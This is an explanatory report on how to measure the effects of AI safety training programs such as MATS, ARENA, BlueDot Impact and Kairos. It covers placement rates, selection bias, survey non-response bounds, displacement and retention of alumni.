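# Measuring the outcomes of AI safety field-building and training programs

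## What these programs do and what their effect means

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research and policy. Field-building is work meant to increase the number, skill or coordination of the people in that effort. Much of it consists of training programs, including introductory courses, student groups, bootcamps, part-time research projects under a mentor, and full-time fellowships. The organizations that run these programs tend to report how many of their alumni now work in AI safety. These counts don't show how many of those alumni would be working in the field without the program, which funders need to know to judge what difference their money made.

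### From a first course to a full-time fellowship

The shortest programs take a few dozen hours and reach thousands of people. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours. In its technical course, participants read and write for two or three hours at a time, then join a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken its courses, some of which cover biosecurity rather than AI, and the organization has raised $71 million.

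Student groups do similar introductory work on campus. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, supports them through its Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives group organizers money and pairs them with mentors who are also organizers. In its first year or so, Kairos helped the network of groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100 and handed out more than $1.4 million in grants. Kairos (2026) reported that Pathfinder now accepts more than 100 organizers a semester, up from 15. It also announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, for Pathfinder and several other Kairos programs.

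Bootcamps are short, full-time and in person. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning engineering in London for five weeks. About 570 people applied for its May and June round, and 26 finished it (ARENA, 2026). Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records one grant of about $1 million, which gives an idea of the budget. ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps, with spring 2026 camps in Western and Central Europe, Canada and South Africa. For summer 2026, it announced free tuition, meals and lodging for cohorts of about 20.

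Other programs let people try research without leaving a job or a degree. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month remote projects. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for a later round and expected to accept well over 500 people. AI Safety Camp has run a similar part-time format since 2018 on a far smaller budget.

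Full-time fellowships are among the most expensive programs. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places each fellow with a mentor from an AI company or a research nonprofit. For its ten-week autumn round, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. It now runs three cohorts a year, up from two. Speaking for MATS during a fundraising round, Ryan Kidd estimated that each additional fellow costs $40,800 and named Coefficient Giving as a major funder. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that the summer 2026 round drew 2,203 applications and led to 126 offers, or 5.7%.

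The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does policy research and trains newcomers to it. Open Philanthropy lists two general-support grants to GovAI totaling $2,995,207. ERA, another fellowship, gives each fellow their own research project. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a former machine-learning engineer who had already taken a BlueDot course and an Oxford undergraduate who had already done research with Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. If the engineer later takes a safety job, both BlueDot and ERA can count it. Adding up the alumni that each program reports would therefore overstate the total number of people trained, which is a separate problem from working out what the programs caused.

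### What a program can change

The counterfactual effect of a program is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. "What happened" can refer to several outcomes, and a program may do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest effect is new entry, where someone works on AI safety who otherwise never would have. A free online course could do this for an engineer who had barely heard of the field. ARENA has less opportunity to do this because it advertises mostly on the 80,000 Hours job board, its own mailing list and established safety channels, where readers already know what AI safety is.

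Acceleration means that a person enters the field sooner than they otherwise would have, rather than entering only because of the program. It is one of ARENA's four stated goals. Its 2026 participants estimated that learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five weeks in London. At face value, the program saved 4.6 weeks per person, or about 2.3 years of work across all 26. But one participant played down the speed and credited ARENA with "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Someone like that would probably never have done the self-study, so the 9.6 weeks are the wrong comparison for them, and the effect looks more like new entry.

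When a program accelerates people's entry into the field, its measured effect depends heavily on the date of measurement. A fellowship might get everybody into the field exactly one year sooner and change nothing else. Six months after it ends, all the fellows would have safety jobs and nobody in an otherwise identical comparison group would. Three years after it ends, the two groups would look the same. The true gain is one year of work per person, which neither measurement shows. The first would suggest that the fellowship recruited people who would not otherwise have entered the field, and the second that it had no effect.

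A program can also improve what someone does in the field without changing when they enter it, by steering them into a better role or improving their research. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 of the 123 who responded credited the program with increased research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS (2026) warns that responding was voluntary and that engaged, successful alumni were overrepresented, so the counts show that the benefits vary but not how large they are. Greater skill improves a person's work wherever they go, but a stronger résumé or a good reference mainly changes which candidate an employer picks, which can help the alum a lot while adding very little to the field.

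Screening can be valuable even if a program doesn't change its participants at all. MATS scores its applicants on rubrics, passes the best to mentors, and lets the mentors rank them. An employer who later sees "MATS" on a résumé benefits from that screening without having to do it. Some programs offer this service deliberately. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot scouts for promising people during its courses and introduces them to hiring managers. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants, for the same purpose. How much effort this saves employers depends on how well the selection predicts good work. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it predicts this well, describing even the best assessment methods as only moderately correlated with job performance.

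### Splitting the observed difference

An obvious way to look for an effect is to compare the people a program admitted with the people it rejected. The trouble is that the program chose the first group for being better, or keener, or both. Selection bias is the part of a difference in outcomes that exists because the people compared were different before the program began. In words:

observed difference = effect on those admitted + selection bias

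To write this in symbols, let $D=1$ for an admitted person and $D=0$ for a rejected one. Let $Y(1)$ be the outcome a person would have if admitted and $Y(0)$ the outcome the same person would have if rejected, where an outcome of 1 means working in AI safety at some chosen date and 0 means not. $E$ stands for the average over a group. Then

$$E[Y(1)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]$$
$$=\big(E[Y(1)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=1]\big)+\big(E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]\big)$$

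The second line subtracts and adds back the same quantity, $E[Y(0)\mid D=1]$, so it holds for any program. This quantity is the average outcome the admitted people would have had without admission. Nobody can observe it, because these people were admitted.

Suppose 80% of the people a program admits end up working in AI safety, compared with 50% of those it rejects, a difference of 30 percentage points. Suppose also that 65% of the admits would have worked in the field without the program. The program's effect on those it admitted is then 80 − 65 = 15 points, and the selection bias is 65 − 50 = 15 points. Of every 100 people admitted, 80 work in the field, 15 of them because of the program.

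The split between effect and selection in that example depends on the 65, which is made up. If it were 80, the program would have no effect on entry and selection would account for all 30 points. If it were 50, the program would account for the whole difference. The two groups' outcomes would look the same in all three cases. A placement rate, the share of alumni who work in AI safety at a given date under a stated definition of that work, is even less informative, because it supplies only the 80, with no comparison. The 75% that MATS gives for its pre-2026 alumni is a placement rate. None of the 17 programs covered in a 2026 audit had published a comparison group, which would be needed to supply the 50.

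Some of the 50% who got into the field anyway may have done so through another training program. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. Rejected applicants can also try other fellowships, of which Kairos and Constellation count more than 20 launched over the past few years. Comparing admitted and rejected applicants can therefore at best measure the effect of one program when the others are available. If the programs are good substitutes for each other, each could have a small effect measured this way even if their combined effect is large.

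### Choosing people who would succeed anyway

Cream-skimming is admitting the applicants most likely to succeed anyway, which raises reported outcomes without raising the program's effect. Suppose that 90% of one group of applicants would enter AI safety without training and 95% would with it, while in a second group the figures are 20% and 50%. A program that admitted the first group would report a higher placement rate than one that admitted the second (95% rather than 50%) but would have a smaller effect (5 percentage points rather than 30).

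A placement rate can overstate a program's effect even when nobody intends to mislead. One of ARENA's two main selection criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. This is sensible, because the engineering skills ARENA teaches are just as useful for building more powerful AI, but it also selects people for the outcome that a placement rate measures. Eight of the 26 participants in the 2026 round came from safety work or another safety fellowship. Six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up for the months after the bootcamp. They had those offers before it began, so ARENA didn't get them the jobs, though it may well make them better at the work. Counting them as placements would add 23 percentage points to ARENA's rate.

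Conversely, Żurek says that when fellowships admit people less committed to the cause, fewer of them may stay in the field, but those who do may be more likely to have stayed because of the program.

Still, programs shouldn't necessarily look for the least likely candidates, because the two-group example treats every entrant as equally valuable, and many people in the field reject that assumption. Kairos assumes that a few people account for a large share of the useful work, so it focuses mostly on roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants. If that assumption is right, getting one exceptional researcher started a year sooner could be worth more than recruiting several ordinary ones who would never have entered the field otherwise. Cream-skimming therefore counts less against a program if the program speeds up or improves the strong people it picks, which a count of who ended up in the field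 can't show.

### Who would have had the job instead

Even a perfect estimate of a program's effect on the people it admits would show only whether they would have got their roles without it, not whether someone else would have filled those roles just as well. When an alum takes a role that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, which is called displacement, the field gains little.

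Of every 100 people in the hypothetical program, 15 entered the field because of it. If employers had equally good runners-up for ten of those 15 jobs, the program improved the staffing of the other five. Some of the ten runners-up may take other safety jobs that would have stood empty, in which case the program improved the staffing of those jobs too. Others will do something unrelated.

Displacement can also distort the comparison between admitted and rejected applicants. If an alum gets a job that a rejected applicant would otherwise have gotten, the admitted group gains a placement and the rejected group loses one. This widens the gap between the groups, even though the number of people working in AI safety does not change.

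Many of the junior research jobs that fellows take probably had other good applicants. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, and BlueDot Impact estimates that only a few thousand people in total are "working to make AI go well". Both figures are rough, and some fellows will already have been in the field or will attend two programs in a year. Still, a single year's fellows appear to be about as numerous as a large part of the existing workforce.

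However, a job can attract many applicants but few whom the employer would hire. Żurek describes organizations as hyper-selective, because they have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners and so look for people who can work alone. If the runner-up doesn't meet that standard, the job may otherwise stay empty, in which case an alum who takes it displaces nobody. The same seems to hold for many operations and management jobs, which draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Not having a head of operations can even stop an organization from hiring researchers, so filling that job may add several people to the field.

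Founders are a different case because they create jobs instead of taking them. According to Kidd's figures, 10% of the people who went through MATS before 2025 had founded a safety organization or team. But founders still compete with each other for grants and scarce senior staff, so they can cause some displacement too, though it is harder to see.

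## Placement rates from alumni surveys

A program has some freedom in choosing both the numerator and the denominator of its placement rate. The denominator can be everyone the program admitted, everyone who finished, or only those who answered a survey. The numerator depends on what work the program counts as AI safety and the date on which it checks. Two programs with identical alumni can therefore publish quite different rates without either making a mistake.

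A placement rate can depend heavily on which outcomes count as placements. In spring 2024, 36 MATS fellows stayed on for an extension phase after the main program. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of them were working full-time on AI safety within five months of MATS, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Only 6%, or about two people, worked at technical safety organizations in December 2024, while a further 33% were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing PhDs. These three shares add up to 61%, so the full-time figure probably includes all three groups. Depending on which groups count, the placement rate could be 6%, 39%, 61% or 83%.

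It isn't obvious which of these is right. A PhD can consist entirely of safety research, but the student may have been enrolled before the fellowship. One alum of an earlier MATS program had gone back to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a project there. That seems a fair placement, though the topic changed and the job didn't. Another alum was a postdoc in an unrelated area who thought about alignment in their spare time, which probably isn't a placement.

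The date also matters. For example, some of ARENA's 2026 participants had jobs lined up before the bootcamp, but those jobs can't show whether anyone stayed in the field.

### MATS's 2024 survey

One of the better-documented placement rates comes from a survey that MATS ran in early to mid 2024. It covered alumni of the first four programs, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, so some people answered about half a year after leaving and others about two years after. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or control, which is research aimed at giving AI systems the right goals and containing them if that fails. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful.

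MATS adds the first two groups to get its headline rate of 78%. It is debatable whether independent researchers should count as placed, and if "placed" means "hired", the rate is 49%. Some people choose to work alone and can do good research that way, but others do it because they haven't found a job. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found working on short-term grants too stressful, and 39% of all respondents thought they would benefit from job recommendations.

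The MATS survey also found that 64% of alumni who had applied for a job, got past the first round of interviews and shared details of what happened next accepted a job offer. This figure is easy to mistake for a placement rate, but only 54% of respondents had got past a first round. Even if all of them shared details, the 64% would amount to about 25 people, or 35% of respondents.

MATS first reported that 7% of surveyed alumni, or five people, were working on capabilities, but later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Two of the five had not completed the program in the period the survey covered. Two others had answered only in September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics. Including the two late responses would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also answered late.

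The survey's categories are also unclear. MATS lists two of those three people as having worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at Anthropic, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a startup incubator, working on "AI safety-boosting startups", which sounds like safety work under most definitions. Some alumni on safety teams at AI companies ticked both the alignment and capabilities boxes. A difference of a few percentage points between two programs could therefore come entirely from how people read the question.

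### What the missing answers could hide

The largest uncertainty in the 2024 survey comes from the alumni who didn't answer it. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't respond. The 78% corresponds to 56 respondents doing alignment research. If none of the nonrespondents were, the true rate would be 56 out of 157, or about 36%. If all of them were, it would be 141 out of 157, or about 90%.

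The same calculation works for any survey. Let $r$ be the response rate and $p$ the share of respondents who count as placed. Then

$$rp \;\le\; \text{true placement rate} \;\le\; rp+(1-r)$$

The width of the range is $1-r$, the share of alumni who didn't answer, whatever the respondents said. For MATS that is 54 percentage points. MATS would have needed answers from about 141 people, roughly twice as many as it got, to narrow the range to 10 points. Under the stricter definition, which counts only people employed or interning in the field, the range runs from about 22% to 76%.

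These bounds assume the worst and best cases, and the true rate is very likely somewhere between them. If the 72 respondents were a random sample of the 157 alumni, the 78% would be a decent estimate, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. But alumni choose whether to answer, and those who have left the field have less reason to fill in a form from an AI safety fellowship and may not enjoy doing it. If the non-respondents were placed half as often as the respondents, the overall rate would be about 57%. The survey can't show whether this guess is better than the 78%, and it is possible, though it seems less likely, that the busiest and most successful alumni ignored the email.

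Higher response rates are possible, at least while a program still has some leverage over its participants. The *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that every student on that course, which paid a stipend, answered its anonymous survey. It is much harder to get every participant to respond two years after they leave. ML4Good asks applicants to commit to filling in surveys after the bootcamp, which takes almost no effort and might help.

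### The 2025 survey

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni about where they worked and how MATS had helped them. The published analysis is unsigned, but it presumably comes from MATS, since it includes advice on running MATS's autumn 2026 selection round. It covers the 106 respondents whose latest program was the fourth or later, because it was limited to programs with application data.

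The survey's written takeaways don't match its data. In a table that splits respondents into nine groups, at least 83% of each group worked at an AI safety organization. Weighted by group size, the table implies a total of 101 of 106 people, or 95%, but the takeaways put the share at "50–80%+". The table also implies that about 81% worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, so most respondents must be counted in both categories. Jobs on safety teams at these companies may have been counted twice, or there may be a mistake in coding the responses. The takeaways also rank professional connections above skills among the benefits of MATS, although more people named skills.

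The survey's timing is also a problem. Of the 106 people, 33 came from the eighth program or its extension. MATS held its seventh program in the winter of 2024–25 and its tenth in summer 2026, so the eighth would have been in summer 2025, when the survey went out. Those 33 people had hardly had time to look for work, but the table lists 32 of them at AI safety organizations. Perhaps some were still in the fellowship and counted it as their employer.

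MATS did not publish a response rate with this analysis, so bounds like those for 2024 can't be calculated. Some of the groups are also very small, and one rate of 100% is based on four people. MATS sensibly suggests treating the survey as evidence about the upper bound of the program's impact, but an upper bound of either 80% or 95% still leaves a wide range of possible values. The 2024 survey remains the better source on where MATS alumni go.

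### Rates without a report behind them

Several other programs advertise placement rates with much less detail. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) collected these claims in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the audit of 17 programs that found no published comparison groups. LASR Labs, which runs a research program in London for 12 to 16 people at a time, says 90% of its alumni have "gone on to work in AI safety/security". Talos, a fellowship for careers in European AI policy, reports a placement rate of 70% (58 of 83 alumni). BlueDot Impact says 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months.

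These numbers don't justify ranking the three programs. "Gone on to work" could include anyone who has held a safety job since LASR, even if they left after a few months, whereas a placement rate describes a particular date. "Security" could also include much ordinary cybersecurity. Talos at least gives the two numbers behind its percentage. If 83 is the total number of alumni, the 25 not counted as placed include anyone Talos couldn't trace, so 70% is a minimum under whatever definition Talos used. If 83 is only the number who replied, the rate has the same weakness as MATS's 78%.

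BlueDot's 25% is the hardest to interpret. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. "Graduates" might mean everyone who finished a course or only those who also answered a survey. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, so some of the roles may be unrelated to AI. It is also unclear whether the figure includes engineers who were already on a safety team when the course began. BlueDot has been more careful in the past. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* stated how many people the course had accepted and how many of them were already working on AI safety.

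LASR's figure appears only in recruitment posts, and Talos's only in a donation appeal. Neither organization has published an impact report. Thomas-Walters observes that programs that do publish reports, such as MATS and ARENA, give lower figures and discuss their limitations. The higher figures may still be accurate. LASR's groups are small and highly selected, and 90% of their members may well have found safety jobs. But an organization writes recruitment posts to attract applicants and has little reason to include a disappointing figure.

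ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows and their employers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the RAND Corporation, but gives no placement rate. ERA has supported more than 200 people and chose whom to feature, so the list can't be used to estimate placement rates for the rest. The list also shows how quickly such records go out of date, since it places one alum at GovAI while a longer profile of the same person gives Microsoft as the current employer.

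### How much programs disclose

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs, used AI to find and extract the programs' published claims, then checked each figure against the live page. Only two of the 17 programs, one of them MATS, published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. Two programs published caveats about their methods next to their main figure, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had set its outcome measures before a cohort began. Some programs also gave different figures for the same thing in different places, which she attributes to outdated numbers rather than bad faith.

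The audit counts Kairos, SPAR and Pathfinder as separate organizations among the 17, although Kairos runs the other two. Merging them would hardly change the results.

The MATS extension shows why the failure to set outcome measures in advance matters. Staff who can choose between 6%, 39%, 61% and 83% after seeing the results will be tempted by the higher figures, and they can easily persuade themselves that the broader definition was the natural one. Writing down the definition and the date beforehand removes that choice.

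ML4Good, which was not among the 17, published an impact assessment shortly after the audit appeared and said the audit had prompted it. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats about the method. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the bootcamps but before it surveyed alumni. It therefore could not choose definitions to suit the survey answers, though staff may already have had a fair idea of how alumni were doing. ML4Good has no comparison group yet but plans to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

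ML4Good also tried to extrapolate from the alumni who answered to those who didn't. This is better than treating the respondents as representative without saying so, because the program has to state an assumption that others can dispute. But the result is still uncertain. With MATS's 2024 numbers, the estimated placement rate is 78% if non-respondents did as well as respondents and 57% if they did half as well, and the survey can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. A program could replace the assumption with evidence by phoning a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

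Before the audit, ML4Good had used its assessment in a funding application without publishing it. The audit measured what programs disclose, so it may have missed private evaluations known only to programs or their funders.

### Private reviews and independent ones

Ryan Kidd of MATS made much the same point in response to Thomas-Walters. He said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never shared the findings publicly, and he expected it had done the same with its other large grantees. He also said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis because its published survey results were by then two years old.

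Kidd was replying in particular to the claim that the best-funded organizations share the fewest details. Thomas-Walters contrasts BlueDot with AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the estimate least flattering to itself. Kidd says AI Safety Camp commissioned the assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programs had no strong reason to do the same. If he is right, the pattern is weak evidence of which programs are more honest, but it suggests that major funders weren't requiring public evaluation.

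Kidd also argued, more contentiously, that an independent analysis isn't necessarily better than a funder's internal one. A critic answered that almost all evaluators prefer outside assessments, and that AI safety organizations too often claim to be exempt from the usual rules. The critic added that choosing grants and measuring effects are different jobs. GiveWell, which recommends charities, decides whether to fund the distribution of oral rehydration salts but relies on specialists to measure what the distribution achieves.

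Kidd then clarified that he would prefer a capable independent team to an internal review, but he doubted whether anyone could assemble one. These programs ultimately aim to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody can directly observe changes in that risk in the near term, and the available proxy measures may mislead. People in the field still disagree, for example, about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has been good or bad for safety. Two evaluators could therefore agree about where every alum works but disagree about which jobs do any good. Kidd thinks that judging this takes expertise in AI safety strategy, which is so scarce that funders struggle to hire for it. He said he would fund a "GiveWell for AI safety" if his position at MATS didn't give him a conflict of interest.

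This is a reasonable argument about who should judge the value of a placement, but it doesn't explain why so few programs publish response rates. Programs don't need to understand AI strategy to report how many people answered a survey, what counted as a safety job and when they asked. A review also doesn't have to be independent to be public. Another participant in the exchange wished that Coefficient Giving would publish its own analyses of grants above $10 million. The funder may keep them private because applicants who knew exactly how it reached its decisions could tailor their proposals to match. But other donors can't check a private review, people choosing between programs can't use it, and rival programs can't learn from it.

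Coefficient Giving received almost 500 applications when it invited proposals from organizations that help people into high-impact careers. It noticed that applicants tracked their outcomes in widely varying ways, and said it was considering an internal project to "help set and share clearer standards".

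## Tracking careers through public profiles

A program can often find out where its alumni work without asking them. Many people keep a LinkedIn profile or a personal website, and researchers publish papers that name their employer. Someone with the full list of participants can look up each person, record their current job and its start date, and decide whether the job counts as AI safety work. This includes alumni who would ignore a survey, which removes much of the non-response problem. Profiles also give the dates of past jobs, so they can show where everyone was exactly one year after a program, which MATS's 2024 survey could not.

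However, it is harder to tell from a profile than from a survey whether someone works on AI safety, because a profile may list only a company and a title like "research scientist". Profiles also go out of date, and people who have left a job without finding another have little reason to update theirs. Publications lag even further, since a paper can come out long after its author has changed fields. Counts of profile tags can also overstate growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found over 300 researchers with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022, but researchers choose their own tags, so some of the increase may come from people relabeling work they already did.

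A program can also look up the public profiles of its rejected applicants, who have little reason to answer its surveys. They could serve as a comparison group, which alumni profiles alone don't provide.

### Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni

Christopher Clay used public profiles to track alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Talos. His post, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, appeared by February 2026 and covers 647 people whose profiles he had collected the previous summer. He judged that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

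Clay warns that he produced the 80% figure very quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to classify the jobs. When a reader asked how he defined AI safety work, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high. Clay pointed out that MATS had reported a similar one, but MATS supplies only a third of his profiles, so the other eight fellowships would have to do about as well on average. Clay agreed that this would be surprising.

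He also found only the alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he guesses these are a third to a half of the total. That fits MATS, where he found 218 of roughly 446 people. One reader suggested that people who leave AI safety may drop MATS from their profiles because new employers won't recognize it, while some senior researchers may remove it to avoid unsolicited messages. The reader thought the first explanation was more likely, which would make the 80% figure too high.

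The bounds used earlier for surveys apply here too. If Clay found half of all alumni and classified them correctly, the true share working in AI safety could be from 40% to 90%. If he found a third, it could be from 27% to 93%. A fellowship could narrow the range a lot by working from its own list of names, because it could look up alumni whose profiles don't mention it. Clay's 647 profiles also include current participants, which raised his figure further if he counted them as working in AI safety.

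Clay shares the raw data only on request because it contains personal information. Even so, a second person could classify the same profiles without seeing his answers, which would show how much the 80% figure depends on his judgment.

### How long people stay

Even an accurate placement rate of 80% would not show how long people stay in the field. A placement rate depends on how many alumni entered the field, how many later left, and how recently the whole group finished the program. A retention rate measures something narrower, the share of entrants still in the field after a given time.

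Suppose a program trains 100 people a year, all of them enter the field immediately, and 10% of those remaining leave each year. After $t$ years the share of a cohort still in the field is $0.9^t$, which is 59% after five years. Now count everyone from the cohort that has just finished back to the one that finished five years ago:

$$\frac{100+90+81+73+66+59}{600}\approx 78\%$$

The program could truthfully advertise 78% even though it loses about two-fifths of each cohort within five years. If each cohort were 30% larger than the one before, the figure would be 84%, and if cohorts doubled every year it would be 92%. Alumni would leave at the same rate in both cases, but a larger share of them would be recent and would have had less time to leave. Growth of 30% a year is realistic, since *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about that rate for staff at non-technical AI safety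 organizations.

A figure of about 80% could also come from a program where a fifth of participants never enter the field and nobody who enters ever leaves. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to follow people from the date they enter. Let $n_k$ be the number of people still in the field at the start of their $k$th year whom the evaluator can follow through that year, and $d_k$ the number who leave during it. The estimated share who stay at least $t$ years is

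$$\left(1-\frac{d_1}{n_1}\right)\left(1-\frac{d_2}{n_2}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{d_t}{n_t}\right)$$

Someone who entered two years ago contributes only to the first two terms, so recent entrants no longer inflate the result. The dates on LinkedIn profiles would be enough for a rough calculation. Clay lists retention after one, two and three years among the questions his data could answer, but he hasn't calculated it.

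MATS's advertised figures are hard to compare because they cover different groups of alumni. In autumn 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its next call for applications gave "about 80%" for alumni in general. Without the cutoff, the figure includes people who had only just finished the main program, and 75 of the 98 researchers in the latest one were staying on for MATS's own extension. A later figure of 75% is for alumni from before 2026, so the fall from 80% doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left the field.

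Apart from an assessment that tracked 101 AI Safety Camp participants, most of the evidence on attrition from AI safety is indirect. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes someone who had planned a major life change to work in the field, burned out quickly and moved back toward a conventional career. The writer knew this person from a residency for people who do operations and field-building. The post also cites a survey of around 80 people in AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, of whom 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was self-selected, and many people consider leaving a job but stay. Still, the post's main criticism is fair, because a program that counts someone as placed and never checks again will miss a departure six months later.

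The effective altruism community, which tries to find the best ways to do good and overlaps with AI safety, has a longer record. In *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), Ben Todd estimated that 95.6% of its roughly 2,000 most engaged members stay each year, which implies that about 20% drop out over five years. People counted as dropouts only if they stopped engaging with the community and also stopped working on paths that it commonly considers high-impact. This test is lenient for measuring retention in AI safety, since an AI safety researcher who switched to animal welfare would count as retained.

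The Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) got almost the same result for people at an online conference who said they worked for effective altruism organizations, finding signs that 95.3% were still involved. Among everyone who had used the Centre's projects in 2020, however, only 50–70% had used one again so far in 2021. That range is probably too low, because the Centre matched people mostly by email address and the year wasn't over. The gap is still large enough to matter for AI safety programs, because someone who has just finished an introductory course probably has more in common with the wider group of users than with established employees.

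Donors fall in between. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* cites an analysis of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away part of their income. Each year 1.7% of members left and another 4.7% stopped replying. The analysis estimated that 5.8% stopped donating each year, and at that rate about 74% would still be giving after five years. *Retention in EA* compares Todd's estimate with retention in other movements. It concludes, with wide error bars, that effective altruism keeps its highly engaged members better than Southern Baptist megachurches do, and about as well as vegetarianism or slightly worse.

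These rates assume that people leave at a steady pace, but a crisis can change that pace. Todd's estimate assumed that the community would continue in roughly its existing form. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. When Rethink Priorities surveyed the community just over a year later, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that participation in its programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in a year. That growth may have come from newcomers, so it doesn't show that the people who had drifted away came back.

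### Jobs at AI companies

A person who leaves a safety nonprofit for an AI company may or may not have left the field. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his dataset, or around 30, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. This group could include security engineers, lawyers and policy staff, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many people work on capabilities. It also can't be compared with the 1.4% in MATS's 2024 survey, in which alumni described their own work.

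The people who use these figures disagree about which jobs do good. In an advertisement for its fellowship, Anthropic says that over 40% of the first cohort later joined the company full-time. It plainly regards this as a success, but it doesn't say which teams they joined. Others think that working for such a company does harm. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. An evaluator who counted every Anthropic job as a safety placement would have to record his resignation as a loss, while someone who shared his concerns might call it a gain.

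If evaluators recorded the employer, the team and the actual task separately, readers could apply their own rule, and evaluators wouldn't have to settle this dispute. Readers often can't do that at present. For example, MATS says that more than 200 of its alumni work at places "including" Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Redwood Research, which combines AI companies, a government body and nonprofits in one total.

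A low number of moves to AI companies can also mean that the companies didn't hire participants who wanted to join. Most fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension wanted to join a frontier lab, but the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. Its follow-up came within five months of the program, which may have been too early.

A program isn't necessarily harmful overall because some of its alumni move to capabilities work. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, one more researcher increases the safety workforce by a larger percentage than the capabilities workforce. Some alumni in capabilities jobs would also have taken them without the program, though public profiles can't show which ones.

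### Why people do several fellowships

Of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of the full dataset, 12.4% had done one before the fellowship he was looking at and 11.1% had done one after it. Both figures include the 13 people who had done one before and one after. The table covers the six fellowships with more than 50 profiles.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
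|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay concludes that ERA may feed people into other fellowships, which surprised him because he considers it about as competitive as most of them. ERA described its 2023 fellowship as being for junior researchers, which may explain the result. Of 84 people from ERA, 17 (20.2%) did a later fellowship, compared with 15 of 218 from MATS. That difference is too large to be chance, but the difference in earlier fellowships could easily be. MATS may be the unusual program, since ERA's rate is close to those of Talos and Apart.

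One reason could be that MATS keeps its fellows longer. Its summer 2026 program ran for 12 weeks, and MATS said about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. ERA's 2023 fellowship lasted eight weeks. Someone who spends over a year at MATS has done only one fellowship, fewer than someone who does eight weeks at ERA and three months in another program. The number of fellowships is therefore a poor measure of how long people spend in training.

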